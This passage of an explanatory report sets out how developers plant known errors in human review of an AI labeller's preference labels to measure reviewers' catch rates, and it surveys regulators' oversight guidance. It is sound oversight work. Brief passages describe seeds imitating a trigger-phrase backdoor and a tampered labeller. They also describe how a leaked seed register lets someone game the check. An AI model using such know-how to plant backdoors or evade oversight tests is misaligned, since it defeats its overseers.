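The most direct way to find out is to ask the reviewers. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, pharmacists were told to telephone whenever they suspected a test customer. They had to give the date, the time and the drug dispensed, so that the researchers could match the call to a visit and drop that visit from the study.

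Reviewers also guess, so the organiser needs to know how often they mistake ordinary labels for tests. Suppose they say that 46% of clean controls are tests, but also 10% of untouched ordinary labels. If d is the share of controls they recognise, and they guess at the same 10% rate about the rest, then d + (1 − d) × 10% = 46%, and d is 40%. This baseline is especially important with rewards like Houston's. If the gift card were worth $5, an analyst would come out ahead on average by guessing whenever the chance of being right was better than one in six.

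The example uses clean controls because reviewers may suspect that an item is a seed only because its label is wrong. With five seeds for every natural error, a reviewer who calls every error a test will be right five times out of six, but the suspicion did not help them catch the error because they had already caught it. Asking reviewers for their reasons, as the Houston laboratory does, helps to separate this kind of suspicion from recognition. A reviewer who answers "I've seen this pair before" rather than "the label is wrong" has given evidence of recognition.

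Clean controls can stand in for seeds only if they have the same traces of planting. If someone rewrote the AI's explanation for every seed, someone has to rewrite it for the controls too. Otherwise reviewers could recognise most of the seeds by their style even though the estimate of d from the controls was close to zero.

Asking about tests also makes reviewers think about them. Hundl and colleagues write that the gift cards created "hyperawareness" of the programme among analysts. A developer could ask only some reviewers and compare their catch rate with the others'. Waiting until the end of a project to ask would avoid the problem, but by then reviewers will have forgotten many of the pairs.

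Developers can measure memory by repeating seeds, without asking reviewers what they remember. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of seeds on first showing and 85% on second showing, but still catch only 70% of new seeds planted in the same weeks as the repeats. General improvement can't explain the difference, so reviewers have probably recognised about half of the repeats. This method doesn't detect seeds that reviewers recognise as tests at first sight. It can also underestimate memory, because a reviewer who remembers accepting a label may accept it again. A developer who just wants to keep memory out of the catch rate can count only first showings.

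Response times are harder to interpret. A reviewer who recognises a seed might reject it within seconds, but workers in Checco and colleagues' study spent longer on the gold questions they knew about. A clear difference in either direction between clean controls and ordinary labels is a warning sign that reviewers recognise the planted items. Comparing seeds with ordinary labels would be misleading, because rejecting any label may take longer than accepting one. Finding no difference is weak evidence that the items go unrecognised, since a worker who wants to avoid notice can spend the same time on both.

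The developer can check all these methods against natural errors, which carry no traces of planting. Without seeing the AI's label or the reviewer's verdict, specialists relabel a sample of ordinary pairs that reviewers have already checked. The developer then counts how many of the wrong labels the reviewers had rejected. If reviewers rejected 85% of the seeds but only 25 of 40 natural errors (62.5%), recognition would explain the whole gap if d were 60%.

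Seeds that were too easy could produce the same gap, and this comparison can't distinguish the two explanations. That doesn't matter for the detection formula, because 62.5% is the better estimate of s either way. The main drawback, besides the work of finding natural errors, is low precision, since the interval around 25 out of 40 runs from 46% to 77%.

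## How would a seeding programme be run on an AI-labelling pipeline?

A developer runs the programme inside the ordinary review queue, after the AI labeller finishes a batch and before the batch goes to training.

1. List the kinds of wrong label that would do harm.
2. Make seeds of each kind and clean controls to match, and have specialists confirm both.
3. Mix them into the review queue after the labeler has finished and before any reviewer starts.
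4. Record which items are planted in a register that reviewers can't open.
5. Score the reviewers' decisions.
6. Remove every planted item before training.
7. Recalculate the detection probability with the measured catch rate.

Most of a seeding programme would be familiar to people who run similar tests in airports or forensic laboratories. Removing the planted errors matters more in AI labelling because, unlike the fictional guns used to test airport screeners, they can cause harm after the test. Any wrong label left in the dataset will be used to train the model.

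### Building the queue

The developer should choose which errors to seed based on the claim they want to make. If they want to claim that the spot-check would expose a careless labeller, they should seed labels that favour long answers or confident falsehoods. If the claim is about tampering, they should seed labels that an attacker might plant, such as ones that favour a harmful answer whenever the prompt contains a certain odd phrase.

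Suppose a prompt asks how to cook dried kidney beans in a slow cooker. Answer A says to boil them hard for ten minutes first, because undercooked beans are poisonous, and answer B skips the boiling. The AI labeller correctly chose A. To make a seed, the developer changes the label to B and adds an explanation that praises B's simplicity. For a clean control, the developer keeps the correct label on a similar pair. The labelling model can write both explanations, if the developer tells it each time which answer to defend, so that seeds and controls share a style.

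Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, describes how to test AI judgments of chemistry results and recommends that a flawed case differ from the correct one in exactly one fact. If the wording changes too, nobody can tell which change the evaluator reacted to. Changing only one fact is hard, and three of the five flawed cases in Lavinda's own pilot changed something else too. With preference pairs, it helps to keep both answers as they are and change only the label and its explanation.

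The developer has to insert seeded errors after the AI labeler has finished its work. If a seeded item went in earlier, the labeler would label it itself, probably correctly, and there would be no error to catch. Inserting the errors late also keeps a tampered labeler from seeing the tests. But each seeded item must look as though it came from the labeler, with the same fields, the same style of item number and a time stamp from the same run.

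The scoring rules should be set before any results come in. Only a reviewer's first decision should count. An "unsure" answer should count as a catch only if someone rechecks unsure items in ordinary work. Labels with more than two possible values need separate scores for noticing an error and for fixing it. In Lavinda's pilot, for example, ChatGPT identified that the scale of an experiment was wrong but kept a conclusion that no longer held at the corrected scale.

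Rejected seeds should also go to the adjudicator, like any other rejection. If reviewers reject 20 of 40 seeds and the adjudicator wrongly overturns two of those rejections, the whole process has caught 18 seeds, or 45%. The discounted formula should use this 45% rate because the spot-check raises an alarm only on confirmed errors.

### Taking the seeds out again

If a developer forgot to remove 200 seeds from a batch of 100,000 pairs with 1,000 natural errors, the share of wrong labels would rise only from 1% to 1.2%. The damage is much greater if the developer also keeps the human-approved labels as a trusted set, perhaps to test a reward model or retrain the labeler. If 600 reviewed items include 200 seeds and reviewers correct half of the seeds, about one in six labels in the trusted set is an error that a person has approved.

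Seeds left in the training data by mistake also share a pattern, because the developer designed them to. If they all favour the longer answer, for example, they push the model towards longer answers. Seeds that imitate a backdoor attack are the worst to leave in, since they could create a real backdoor in the model.

The safest arrangement is to keep seeds out of the dataset. The review queue holds the planted items alongside copies of the real ones. The training export reads from the original dataset and accepts a reviewer's correction only when its item number belongs to a real pair, so a forgotten seed can't enter the training data. The developer can still search the finished export for the text of every planted pair, because copying or merging files sometimes gives items new numbers.

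The developer has to remove clean controls too, since a reviewer who wrongly "corrects" one creates a new error. The developer should also exclude all planted items from reports on the labeler, because the planted errors would otherwise be counted as the labeler's.

### Keeping the register secret

The register lists each planted item with its original label, planted label, error type, date of use and the reviewers who have seen it. Few people need access to it, and neither reviewers nor a manager whose bonus depends on the team's catch rate should have it. The review software shouldn't store it either, because anyone who inspects the page may be able to see a hidden "test" field.

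Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that human oversight gives attackers a new target, and list bribery, coercion and disgruntled employees among the threats. A reviewer with a leaked register of seeds could reject the seeds, approve everything else and score 100% while catching no real errors. Someone tampering with labels could use the register to find which types of error the developer never tests.

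After a suspected leak, the developer has to replace the pool and discard all scores recorded since the last date when the register was certainly secure. The register also needs a backup, because if it is lost, nobody can tell which labels are false.

### Dividing 600 reviews

Each seed uses up a review that could have gone to a real label. Suppose a developer has capacity for 600 reviews, 1% of the labels in the batch are wrong, and reviewers catch exactly half the seeds they see. If the developer already knew that the catch rate, s, was 50%, all 600 reviews could go to real labels, and the chance of catching at least one wrong label would be 95%. Measuring s lowers that chance because seeds take up some of the reviews and the estimate of s is still uncertain.

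A cautious detection claim uses the lower bound on s. A one-sided 95% bound is enough here, rather than the two-sided intervals used earlier, because only an overestimate of s can make the claim too strong. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 seeded errors, the bound is 36%, the value of s at which they would catch 20 or more only 5% of the time.

| Seeds | Real labels checked | Lower bound on s | Chance of detection at that bound | The same, with one clean control per seed |
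|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 580 | 30% | 83% | 82% |
| 40 | 560 | 36% | 87% | 85% |
| 100 | 500 | 41% | 87% | 81% |
| 200 | 400 | 44% | 83% | 59% |

With 20 seeds, the developer checks many real labels but has to assume that reviewers catch only 30% of errors. With 200, the lower bound on the catch rate is much closer to 50%, but a third of the reviews are used for the test. Without controls, the best number is about 70 seeds, which gives an 88% chance, though anything from 40 to 100 does almost as well. The chance falls to 73% with ten seeds and 74% with 300.

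I would also lean toward the low end because of how seeding changes the queue. With 40 seeds, about 8% of the items have wrong labels, which is already far more than reviewers would normally see. With 200 seeds, it is 34%, and the measured catch rate would be a poor guide to ordinary work.

Clean controls take as much review time as seeds and do not raise the lower bound on s. Adding one control per seed loses two points with 40 seeds but 24 points with 200, because only 200 reviews remain for real labels. A developer with an adjudicator needs fewer controls. If the adjudicator finds that reviewers wrongly rejected 11 of 560 real labels, this gives a false rejection rate of about 2% without any controls. Controls are still worth including to guard against reviewers recognising the seeds.

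Planting a few seeds in every batch seems better than running one large test, because the estimate of the reviewers' catch rate improves as results accumulate. If a developer plants 40 new seeds in each of ten batches and reviewers catch 200 of the 400, the lower bound on the catch rate is 46%. At that rate, 560 checks of the next batch have a 92% chance of detection. This assumes that the reviewers and the errors stay much the same, and the uncertainty would be wider if reviewers had very different catch rates.

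The developer needs to keep the pooled catch rate up to date. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems wears down the skills people need to oversee them. If that happens to label reviewers, results from a year ago will overstate the current team's catch rate, and the developer should give recent seeds more weight or drop the old ones.

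### What to do about a low rate

Suppose the developer has planted 40 seeds and can rely on a catch rate of only 36%. The simplest response is to check more labels. Restoring a 95% chance of detection takes about 830 real checks, 270 more than the 560 already done. This works if reviewers catch each type of error that matters at least some of the time, so the developer should look at the results for each type before paying for more checks.

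Another response is to add a reviewer who doesn't see the AI's label. The Swedish census office made a similar change when it moved to independent verification. Hiding the label might raise the catch rate from 50% to 80%, though this is only a guess. In that case, if a second person reviewed 300 pairs without the label after someone else had checked them with it, the two together would have a 93% chance of detection, provided they missed errors independently. Using the same 600 reviews to check 600 different pairs once each, all with the label hidden, would give 99%. So if hiding the label helps that much, it makes sense to hide it from everyone.

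Blind review creates work for the adjudicator. If a tenth of the pairs are close calls and the reviewer differs from the AI on half of those, 600 reviews will produce about 30 disagreements in which neither side is clearly wrong. The developer also needs to measure the blind reviewers' catch rate separately, by planting the same pairs and counting how often their choice differs from the seeded label.

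Retraining reviewers is suited to errors they miss because they don't know a rule. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recommends showing overseers examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. After retraining, the developer has to measure the detection rate again with new seeded errors. The higher rate applies only to later batches. Errors in batches approved before the training had the old, lower chance of being caught, so some of those batches may need another check.

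If the developer can do none of this, it can make a weaker claim. With 560 checks, no confirmed errors and a catch rate of 36%, the spot-check gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.5%, rather than below 1%. The catch rate is itself a 95% lower bound, so the risk that at least one of the two bounds is wrong could be close to 10%.

Sometimes the labeler itself needs fixing. The EDPS warns against treating human oversight as a safety net for a defective system, and improving the labeler leaves reviewers with fewer errors to catch.

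### When to tell reviewers what they missed

The EDPS report praises threat image projection for its instant feedback. For label reviewers, such feedback is most useful when a short explanation would fix the problem, such as when half the team has misread a guideline. It will do little for a reviewer who doesn't know enough chemistry or tax law to judge the answers.

Reviewers may remember the seeds they are shown in feedback, so any seed used this way should be removed from the pool for the whole team, not just for the person who missed it.

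Teaching reviewers from natural errors can save seeds for measurement. The adjudicator's files contain real mistakes that one reviewer caught and correct labels that someone wrongly rejected, and the whole team can study these without learning anything about the tests. The developer can withhold results on the seeds until the measurement is over, then go through the missed ones and retire them.

### Treating reviewers fairly

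Reviewers should know before they start that some items are tests, what the scores are for and who will see them. If they found out by accident, they would have good reason to distrust the programme, and those who feel tricked may put their effort into spotting tests.

Small samples make individual scores unreliable. Under a rule that dismisses anyone who catches fewer than half of five seeds, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 70% would fail 16% of the time, so in a team of 20 such reviewers about three would lose their jobs through bad luck. A reviewer with a true rate of 40% would pass 32% of the time. With 40 seeds, the better reviewer would fail less than 1% of the time and the weaker one would pass about 13% of the time, but a reviewer might need months to see that many. Until then, a low score is a reason to look at the reviewer's work but a poor basis for cutting their pay.

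A faulty seed makes this worse, because one arguable label can lower a reviewer's score by 20 points when they have seen only five seeds. Reviewers therefore need a way to appeal, and if an appeal succeeds, the developer should remove that seed from everyone's score. Appeals show reviewers which items were tests, so the developer has to retire those seeds afterwards. Losing them is a real drawback, but a smaller one than keeping a seed whose label was right all along.

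A low catch rate may also have more to do with working conditions than with the individual reviewer. In the emissions experiment, rejecting a reading sometimes took more work than accepting it, and reviewers paid by the label would often face the same temptation to accept. The EDPS report describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically issued debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but investigators found that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. In Poland, advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Staff in either system would probably have caught few seeded errors, and retraining them would not have removed the pressure from targets or managers.

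For this reason, the EDPS wants failures to lead to a search for root causes and warns against scapegoating overseers. It also says that effective oversight requires stable contracts, fair wages and enough time for each decision.

### What regulators ask for

Public bodies have begun to recommend planted errors for people who oversee AI, though Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require them. The article, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

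The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. Awareness is a weak substitute for measurement, since the Pakistani physicians had been trained to use AI and still followed bad advice. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some policing, migration and border work. An AI labeler that only prepares training data would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

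These rules are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards are also late. In Germany, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) presents a draft standard on human oversight that has separate clauses on "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". DIN took public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026.

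Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways auditors might apply Article 14. They could use a checklist to confirm that overseers have been trained and that there is a stop button, or they could test empirically whether overseers notice wrong outputs. Checklists are cheap, but an arrangement that doesn't work can still pass. Tests need money and expertise, and their results may not carry over to other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two. Cost is a weaker objection for label review than for self-driving cars, because reviewers already work through a queue that records every decision. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine also calls for tests of human oversight in each high-risk application.

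The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, contains the clearest official recommendation. It includes regular "red team" anomaly injections, with a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond. Institutions should run these only where they won't harm operators' performance or affect members of the public. A labelling pipeline can meet this condition fairly easily if the seeds are removed before training.

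The EDPS checklist also suggests "error detection rate" and "override frequency" as measures of oversight. Only the detection rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but that figure can't show how many they should have refused. The checklist doesn't specify what detection rate would be good enough.

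Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suggests in *Human review* that organisations use "mystery shopping exercises", which involve deliberately misleading information, to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful. The wording is unclear, but it probably means that an organisation gives reviewers something false and sees whether they object. The ICO lists these exercises only under "Options to consider". Its stated expectations include logs of overridden decisions, manageable caseloads and a documented test plan with target accuracy rates, but those targets are for the AI system, not the reviewers.

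Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat error detection as one of three ways in which oversight can reduce harm. They write that it depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. A catch rate doesn't measure that last factor, but a developer could test it separately by letting one confirmed seed be escalated to see whether anyone holds back the batch.

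TinyFish published an interview with a fictional head of a hospital team that plants errors in AI-assisted work, so the falling detection rates in it are not data about everyday practice. The medical results described earlier came from research trials rather than routine work. OpenAI measured how often its contractors caught planted bugs but didn't publish the figure.
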